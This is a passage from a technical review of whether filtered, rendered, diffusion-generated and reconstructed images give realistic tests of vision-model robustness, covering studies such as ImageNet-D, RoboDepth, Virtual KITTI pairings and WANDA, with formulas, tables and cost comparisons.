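The failure at night is unsurprising, since the brightness filter makes an image lighter. The fog filter ignores distance, which may explain its poor result. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test depth-based fog, but they list 3DCC as future work. If depth-based fog raised the correlation from 0.35 to, say, 0.80, that would support 3DCC much more strongly than its comparison with After Effects does. None of the 15 filters simulates rain, so the researchers couldn't examine it separately.

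The ACDC photographs were also taken in different places from the Cityscapes ones, so the real test doesn't measure the effect of weather alone. Because ACDC has clear-weather photographs of its own locations, researchers could isolate the effect of the fog by subtracting each network's score in fog from its score on the clear photographs. They could then compare this drop with the drop caused by the filter.

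### Do better models simply do better everywhere?

The frost filter pastes a picture of ice crystals over the photograph. The result looks nothing like fog, yet the networks' scores on it predict their scores in real fog better than their scores on the fog filter do. A correlation between models' scores on a filter and on real photographs is therefore weak evidence that the filter is realistic. If some networks are better than others at almost everything, any two tests of moderate difficulty will rank them similarly.

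One way to check is to remove the part of the agreement that ordinary accuracy explains. Let $a$ be the correlation between the rendered set and another test set, $b$ the correlation between the rendered set and ImageNet, and $c$ the correlation between the other test set and ImageNet. The partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains among models with the same ImageNet rank, is

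$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}}$$

For Leinberger's main set and ObjectNet, $a$ is 0.831 and $b$ is 0.596. His table does not include $c$, but whatever its value, the result cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2-b^2}{1-b^2}} \approx 0.72$$

Ordinary accuracy therefore does not explain the agreement between the renderings and ObjectNet.

But the same calculation for ImageNet-Sketch gives a minimum of 0.81, even though drawings resemble neither a rendered bus nor a photograph of a kettle on a bed. A likely explanation is that some networks, especially large ones trained on varied collections, perform better on any kind of unfamiliar image. Leinberger's renderings measure that ability, which makes them useful for choosing a network. The correlation doesn't show that the renderings accurately reproduce the effect of an overhead view or a glass surface.

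The agreement may also disappear once developers train for a test. In RoboDepth, the benchmark for depth estimators, Kong and colleagues trained one network further on individual corruptions. This tended to reduce the error on the corruption used for training, but training on severe weather or movement often did little for the others and could make the network less robust overall. A network trained on a fog filter could therefore rise in a ranking based on that filter without improving in real fog.

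### Which conditions do the most harm?

High correlations across models don't show which causes of failure are worse. Every network in a study could do worse in real fog than in real snow, but worse with the snow filter than with the fog filter, even if filter and real scores correlated perfectly for each condition. Engineers therefore can't use the correlations published by Agnihotri and colleagues to decide whether to worry more about fog or snow.

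Results from photographs and renderings roughly agree that an unusual orientation does more harm than an unusual room. Barbu and colleagues found this for ObjectNet, and it also holds for ResNet-50 in Leinberger's set.

This is thin evidence. ObjectNet turns the object in a real room, whereas the thesis moves the camera, and the sizes of the effects depend on which orientations and rooms the researchers chose. ObjectNet also doesn't vary material or light in a controlled way, so it can't confirm one of the thesis's more surprising results, that glass is nearly as damaging as an overhead view.

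### Comparing pixel statistics

Kong and colleagues tried to check whether the simulated corruptions were realistic. They reasoned that adding realistic night or fog to clean photographs should give about the same distribution of pixel values as real photographs taken at night or in fog. To keep other differences out of the comparison, they used datasets that contain clean and corrupted images from the same types of camera and the same places. These were ACDC, Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes and nuScenes, a driving dataset that includes night scenes.

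This test can catch an obvious mistake, such as a night filter that leaves the sky too bright. It can't check whether fog thickens with distance, because a histogram of pixel values doesn't record where the pixels are. If the near and far halves of a street have the same mix of colours in clear air, a realistic image with thicker fog on the far half has the same histogram as an unrealistic one with thicker fog on the near half.

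Foggy Cityscapes is also an odd choice of reference because its fog is itself simulated on clear photographs, so agreement with it shows only that two simulations are alike.

In a second check, Kong and colleagues trained MonoDepth2, a common depth estimator, on corrupted images from KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Germany, and then tested it on nuScenes and Foggy Cityscapes. The extra training helped, most clearly on Foggy Cityscapes. This check is more relevant than a histogram because it measures the network's errors. But training on varied images often helps even when they are unrealistic, and a control with deliberately unrealistic corruptions would show how much of the gain depends on realism.

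Kong and colleagues write that their corruptions are realistic enough "to a certain extent". Their conference poster, *The RoboDepth Benchmark*, makes the stronger claim that the realism is "proven via pixel distributions", but comparing pixel distributions cannot prove that the corruptions are realistic.

### The same scene photographed and rendered

The best evidence on absolute scores comes from pairs of images, one real and one rendered, that show the same scene from the same position. Researchers have built such pairs mainly for driving. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes several degrees of correspondence:

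- nuCarla copies the camera layout and data format of nuScenes but not its scenes.
- DIVA-Sim rebuilds recordings from nuScenes in a simulator, with the same roads and the same movements of cars and people.
- Virtual KITTI also reproduces the buildings and trees in recordings from KITTI.

The paper's method starts from a detailed 3D map of an area, so it can produce an aligned rendering for any recording made there.

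Objects in the background can affect the results. If the simulator leaves out a row of trees, it also leaves out the shadows they cast on the road, and a network that confuses shadows with lane markings will do better on the rendering than on the photograph.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses the pairs of real and virtual frames from Virtual KITTI 2, whose virtual camera follows the path of the real one frame by frame. It compares three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable part of the road and the lane lines. Their weights and settings stay fixed because the aim is to judge the simulation for a given network, not to adapt the network to it.

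For a network $F$, a photograph $x_r^{(i)}$ and its rendered partner $x_s^{(i)}$, the simplest paired measure is the difference in output:

$$\delta_i = F(x_r^{(i)}) - F(x_s^{(i)})$$

The average of these differences can hide serious disagreement. Suppose a steering network turns 2 degrees too far left on half of the renderings and 2 degrees too far right on the others. The average difference is zero, but every prediction is wrong by 2 degrees. If every error were 2 degrees to the left, the average would reveal it, and a researcher could correct for it. A paired study therefore needs the spread of the differences as well as their average.

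Equal outputs are not quite enough either, because a network might steer correctly by the lane markings in the photograph but by the edge of the grass in the rendering. Its outputs would then match until a test removed the markings.

Pairs in ordinary weather measure the sim-to-real gap in ordinary weather. Virtual KITTI 2 also has foggy and rainy versions of its drives, but KITTI has no matching real drives in fog. To check the effect of fog, a researcher needs four scores for each network. With invented numbers, the photographs might give 90% in clear air and 70% in fog, and the renderings 80% and 60%. The rendered scores are all 10 points too low, but fog costs 20 points in both cases:

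$$(90 - 70) - (80 - 60) = 0$$

In this example, the effect of fog transfers from renderings to real photographs, although the absolute scores do not. If the model scored 40% on the foggy renderings instead, the measured effect would be −20 percentage points, and the test would exaggerate the harm from fog.

Tests on single frames also miss the consequences of an error. When a real car steers slightly wrong, its position changes, and so does the next image its camera records. A difference between simulated and real images that is too small to matter in any single frame can still push a car out of its lane after a few seconds. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore compares a complete driving system running in simulation, in the real world and in mixed reality, which combines real and simulated elements. Most earlier methods for making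 simulated images more realistic run offline or only in simulation.

### Where real reference photographs are possible

Focus blur is probably the easiest corruption to check against reality. A researcher photographs a kitchen twice from a tripod, once through a narrow lens opening that keeps everything sharp and once through a wide opening that blurs the kettle. At the common settings of f/16 and f/2, the narrow opening lets in 1/64 as much light, so the sharp picture needs an exposure 64 times as long and nothing in the room may move. The researcher then adds 3DCC's blur to the sharp picture and runs the model on all three images.

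Even without exact surface normals, the researcher can measure how much the model's prediction changes between the sharp picture and each blurred one, and check whether the two kinds of blur change it in the same way. Photographs taken with a real lens would replace the After Effects images. This test would not show which prediction is more accurate, since that requires ground truth.

Real photographs can also settle how the overhead view affects a classifier. Suppose a team photographs 200 objects from the front and from above, and the model's answer differs between the two views for 100 of them. The typical error of the measured drop is then $\sqrt{100}/200$, or 5 points, by the formula for paired images. That is small enough to distinguish a drop of 26 points from one of 48, the two outcomes that Leinberger's renderings leave open for DINOv2-L. The 400 photographs would cost about 200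 dollars at ObjectNet's wage cost of nearly 50 cents per usable photograph.

Comparing weather conditions takes longer. A team can photograph a street on a clear day and return in fog, and the people who label the foggy picture can consult the clear one. The clear picture helps them label buildings and kerbs but not cars and pedestrians, which will have moved. A depth scan from the clear day has the same limit.

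Some conditions are too dangerous to stage for a photograph, such as a child running in front of a car at dusk. *PUG* also gives rare driving events as an example of where real data can be very difficult to obtain. A team has to rely on rendering for the moment when the child runs into the road, but it can still photograph the harmless parts, such as the street at dusk with a dummy at the kerb, and check whether the model behaves the same way on a rendering of that scene.

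## Can image generators and reconstructed scenes replace the renderer?

With an image generator, a researcher can type "a kettle on a bed" and get a convincing picture without building a 3D scene or computing how light moves through it. Two other methods keep part of the 3D scene. One uses a neural network to make game-engine images look more like photographs, and the other reconstructs a real room from photographs of it.

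All three can produce realistic images, but a robustness test also needs reliable labels and control over single settings.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise. During training, software mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the photograph gradually disappears. The network receives $x_t$ and a caption and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, often about 50. Many generators do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end.

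The prompt steers each step. The software estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but pictures from the same prompt then look more alike.

Some generators also accept a layout, such as a depth map or a map that marks the road and the cars. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models to test classifiers and an object detector. Its driving test combines a generator fine-tuned on real road scenes with street images that have segmentation labels. A layout constrains the generated image but doesn't guarantee what it will contain. Pasios (2026) writes in *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* that diffusion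 models often invent things even when given several such maps.

A renderer takes the label "kettle" from the scene, but with an image generator the label is only what the researcher requested. The picture may show a teapot, or a kettle that merges with the quilt, so someone has to check it. A generator also doesn't provide exact depth values or surface normals. Another network could estimate them from the picture, but a test of a depth estimator would then compare one network's estimates with another's.

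### ImageNet-D

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D*, a test set for classifiers, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The object class named in the prompt serves as the label.

The first pictures were too easy, as one version of CLIP recognised 94 to 96% of them, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs and 66.9% of ObjectNet's. The researchers therefore kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people had checked these, 4,835 remained. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that were not used to filter the pictures.

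| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 76.0 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 72.0 |

LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 answer in words, so the researchers gave them two options, the requested class and the wrong class that CLIP ranked as most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa did no better than chance on ImageNet-D, and the rows for these two models are not comparable with the others.

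The low scores are weak evidence that unusual backgrounds confuse classifiers, because the filter alone can produce scores that low. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell to 11.1%, lower than on ImageNet-D. Comparing unfiltered pictures of backpacks in ordinary and odd places would better measure the effect of the background.

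The filter also makes it harder to compare ImageNet-D with flat corruptions. The training method DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent real robustness. But ImageNet-D's pictures were chosen partly because a ResNet-50 fails on them, and they vary in background and material instead of blur and noise. The result suggests that resistance to one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

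### Wrong labels pass the filter

If a picture shows a teapot but is labeled "kettle", a classifier that correctly answers "teapot" is marked wrong. A filter that keeps pictures on which models are marked wrong therefore also keeps mislabeled pictures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated pictures show the wrong object, and all four models give an answer that differs from the label for each of these. If all four also misclassify 30 other pictures whose labels are correct, the filter keeps 50 pictures. Mislabeled pictures then make up 40% of the test set, up from 2% of the original pictures.

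Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels people have since checked again. The four-model filter kept 10.8% of the photographs. Of these, 41.4% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. The share of wrongly labelled photographs that passed the filter is therefore

$$\frac{0.414 \times 0.108}{0.111} \approx 40\%$$

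whereas only about 7% of the correctly labelled ones passed.

The released ImageNet-D should contain fewer wrong labels than this, because people checked it after the filter. Graduate students went through the pictures first, then ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each picture in a sample. The workers were asked whether they could recognise the requested object and whether it could be used as that kind of object. Zhang and colleagues report 91.09% agreement. If that is the share of answers that confirmed the label, about one answer in eleven disputed it.

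The questions also don't rule out a second correct answer. In one of the published examples, the label is "ladle" and CLIP answers "mixing bowl". A worker could agree that the object could serve soup and still think it is a bowl.

Careful checking can limit label errors. Guo also audited ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool classifiers, which people had screened for clear images of single objects. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, although this estimate comes from one person's judgment of 140 pictures. In ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs selected because models fail on them, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label.

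Two software-testing studies, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), have people check whether a generated picture is recognisable at all and, separately, whether it still has the expected label. A clear picture of a teapot would pass the first check but fail the second if the expected label were something else. The 2022 study calls automatic checks a useful proxy but relies on people for a precise judgement.

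### Changing one thing at a time

The prompts "a backpack in a wheat field" and "a backpack in a swimming pool" normally produce two different backpacks, seen from different angles and in different light. If the classifier fails on only one, the background may not be the cause. Averaging over many pictures removes random differences but not systematic ones. For example, a pool prompt may tend to produce half-submerged bags.

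*CNS-Bench* (2025) improves this control by changing generated pictures in graded steps, so researchers can see the strength at which a classifier begins to fail. It filters out pictures that no longer show the right class. It also acknowledges that the intended change is not always the cause of a failure, because the generator has learned associations from its training data. For example, a step towards heavier snow could also change an animal's coat or pose.

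### Better-looking images, worse training data

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer image generators, which make more convincing pictures, also make more useful training data. With each of thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, they made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those pictures, and tested it on real photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt contained only the class name.

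| Source of the training images | Year | Tested on photographs | Tested on images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The same network trained on real photographs reached 73.0%. The decline with newer generators is not perfectly steady, but it also appeared in smaller tests of object detection and segmentation.

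One cause is a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real photographs whose features, as computed by a network, are close to those of at least one generated picture. If a generator always draws a polished kettle in the middle of a tidy stove, its pictures cover only a small share of real kettle photographs. Prompts that described real photographs in detail raised both coverage and accuracy.

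The other cause is poor fine detail. A network given only estimated depth maps, and so forced to rely on shape, transferred to real data better than one given only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Better prompts did little to improve the textures.

None of this proves that generated pictures make bad tests. Ten thousand similar kettles teach a network little about kettles in general, but each picture can still be a fair question about one kettle. Three of the findings do matter for testing, however:

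- Networks trained on photographs found the newer generators' pictures increasingly easy. A test made from simple prompts would therefore overestimate accuracy, much as CLIP scored higher on the unfiltered pictures for ImageNet-D than on photographs.
- The compression inside a generator damages fine detail. When the researchers passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression before training, accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. For a network that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. A test of noise or slight blur depends on that detail.
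- Newer generators often centre the object and make the background plain or blurry. A focus test needs a baseline picture that is sharp everywhere.

### Enhancing game-engine images

Pasios starts with a game-engine image that already has labels, instead of generating a picture from nothing. First, FLUX.2-4B Klein, an image-editing diffusion model, makes the materials and lighting more realistic, using a prompt that includes an instruction to keep every object in place. Then REGEN, a network trained to make simulated streets resemble a particular set of photographs, adjusts the result to look like KITTI or Cityscapes.

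To measure realism, Pasios uses CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy (CMMD). CLIP turns each image into a list of features, and the metric compares the features of the photographs with those of the synthetic images. With $x$ and $x'$ for the features of two random photographs, $y$ and $y'$ for those of two random synthetic images, and $k$ for a measure of similarity, CMMD is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

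It is zero when both sets have the same distribution of features. Lower values in this table mean a closer match.

| Images | Virtual KITTI 2 against KITTI | Virtual KITTI 2 against Cityscapes | Grand Theft Auto V against KITTI | Grand Theft Auto V against Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 4.81 | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| FLUX only | 2.49 | 4.56 | 5.67 | 5.33 |
| REGEN only | 2.73 | 3.92 | 4.73 | 4.86 |
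| Both | 1.78 | 3.75 | 3.96 | 4.33 |

The first column is the fairest comparison because Virtual KITTI 2 copies the scenes in the KITTI photographs. In that column, the combination cuts the distance by about half. For the Grand Theft Auto images, part of the distance comes from the viewpoint, because they show streets from a drone while KITTI and Cityscapes show them from a car. An enhancer that doesn't change the composition cannot remove that part.

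CMMD compares whole sets of images, so a low value doesn't show that a network makes the same mistakes on an enhanced image as on the matching photograph. Virtual KITTI 2 would let researchers check this frame by frame.

Pasios checks the labels by running existing networks on the images before and after enhancement and scoring the outputs against the original labels. On Virtual KITTI 2, a segmentation network's mean intersection over union rose from 52.2% to 53.4% with the KITTI look and 55.9% with the Cityscapes look. On the Grand Theft Auto images, an object detector scored 48.2% before enhancement, and 49.1% and 47.7% on the two enhanced versions. Pasios concludes that the images still match their labels.

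The check would probably catch widespread damage, but it mixes two effects. If better textures raised a network's score by six points and shifted outlines lowered it by three, the score would rise by three and the shifted outlines would go unnoticed. An average over all classes can also hide the loss of a few distant pedestrians. A stronger check would be to have people outline objects in some of the enhanced images and compare their outlines with the original labels.

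Depth and surface normals are even less certain. Pasios includes depth estimation among the suitable uses but tests only segmentation and detection. FLUX makes significant changes to geometry, even though the prompt forbids them. A car door could change shape within its old outline and so have different surface normals.

Enhancement can also alter the condition being tested. The prompt includes film grain and "shallow depth of field where appropriate", so FLUX may add noise or focus blur that the researcher did not set. REGEN might thin the fog in a rendered street because the photographs it imitates show mostly clear weather. Pasios notes that diffusion models treat successive video frames inconsistently. These models may also treat the foggy and clear versions of a street differently, which would spoil a paired comparison. A test maker could instead enhance the clear image once and then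 add depth-based fog, though the fog would still rely on the depth map from before enhancement.

### Rooms rebuilt from photographs

Gaussian splatting stores a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. Software draws the blobs from the positions where a camera took real photographs, compares the results with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs until they match. To colour a pixel, it blends the blobs from front to back:

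$$C = \sum_i c_i\,o_i \prod_{j<i}(1-o_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$, and $o_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. Drawing is fast because it doesn't require tracing light paths.

The camera can move freely near the places where the photographs were taken, but it soon reaches surfaces that no photograph shows. Moving the kettle is harder, because its blobs have no label or clear boundary. *Worlds in One Demo* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2026) avoids this problem with WANDA, a system that turns one demonstration by a robot into varied training data. An image generator removes the robot and the objects it handles from the pictures and fills the gaps. WANDA then rebuilds the empty room as blobs and the objects as separate meshes. The Isaac Sim simulator renders the robot and objects in new positions, and the software places them over the room.

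Lighting is harder to change because a plain splat stores the colours in the photographs, including the shadows and highlights. To move a lamp, a researcher would first have to separate the colour of each surface from the light on it, as Hypersim's label layers do. WANDA varies the light on the robot and objects in Isaac Sim. A rendered kettle pasted onto a photographed counter does not automatically cast a shadow on it.

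Label quality varies within the same picture. The inserted kettle comes from a mesh, so its mask, depth and surface normals are exact. The room's depth is an estimate, which is least reliable where the blobs of a near edge and a far wall overlap. The room's walls and furniture have no class names until a person or a network adds them.

Distances in metres need a known scale as well. WANDA takes it from the height of the robot's camera. WANDA can also use Marble, a commercial model that creates a 3D world from a single photograph. These worlds often have no reliable scale, so a vision-language model estimates the height of familiar objects. If it estimates that a 90 cm counter is 99 cm high, every distance in the room will be 10% too large. Most of a world made from one photograph is also made up, so it may be a plausible room, but it is a poor copy of a particular one.

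WANDA took 765 GPU-hours to generate 251.6 hours of robot data. At 30 frames a second from three cameras, that is about 81 million images, or roughly 0.03 seconds of GPU time each. At the A100's rental price, each image would cost about 0.004 cents, but WANDA ran on L40S cards, which may have a different price. The robot and objects took 453 of those hours and the rooms took 311. These are training images, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a test set of separate scenes would cost more per image.

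Five robot policies trained on this data completed an average of 54.8% of the steps in their tasks, while policies trained on the single real demonstration completed none. The images are evidently realistic enough to be useful. But without the extra variation in robot and object positions, the average fell to 15.7%, so much of the gain came from that variation and not from the look of the rooms. Guo and colleagues leave evaluating robots in reconstructed scenes to future work.

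### Comparison with path tracing

| Method | Labels | Control | Realism | Computing cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing | Exact class, depth and normals once people have named the objects | Any setting in the scene | Accurate light, but only as good as the scene | About 67 cents for Hypersim |
| Diffusion model | Class, after a human check | A new prompt changes the whole picture | Convincing, with weak fine texture | About 0.6 cents for five seconds of GPU time |
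| Enhanced game-engine image | Masks that seem to fit, with depth untested | Full control before enhancement, less after it | Closer to the chosen photographs | About 0.11 cents, plus the enhancement |
| Reconstructed room | Exact for inserted meshes, estimated for the room | Camera and inserted objects, but not the room's light | Like a photograph near the original viewpoints | About 0.004 cents for a video frame |

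The five seconds for the diffusion model are an assumption, and each further second on a rented A100 adds about 0.11 cents. Filtering and checking can cost far more than generating the picture. Zhang and colleagues had at least 111,098 generated pictures that their filter models recognised. If these came from the same pool as the 4,835 they kept, they made at least 24 pictures for each one in the test set, which would cost about 14 cents at the assumed speed. Having ten people check each kept picture for ten seconds, at ten dollars an hour, adds 28 cents. A filtered and checked picture would then cost about 42 cents, not far below Hypersim's 67, and it would have a class label but no depth map.
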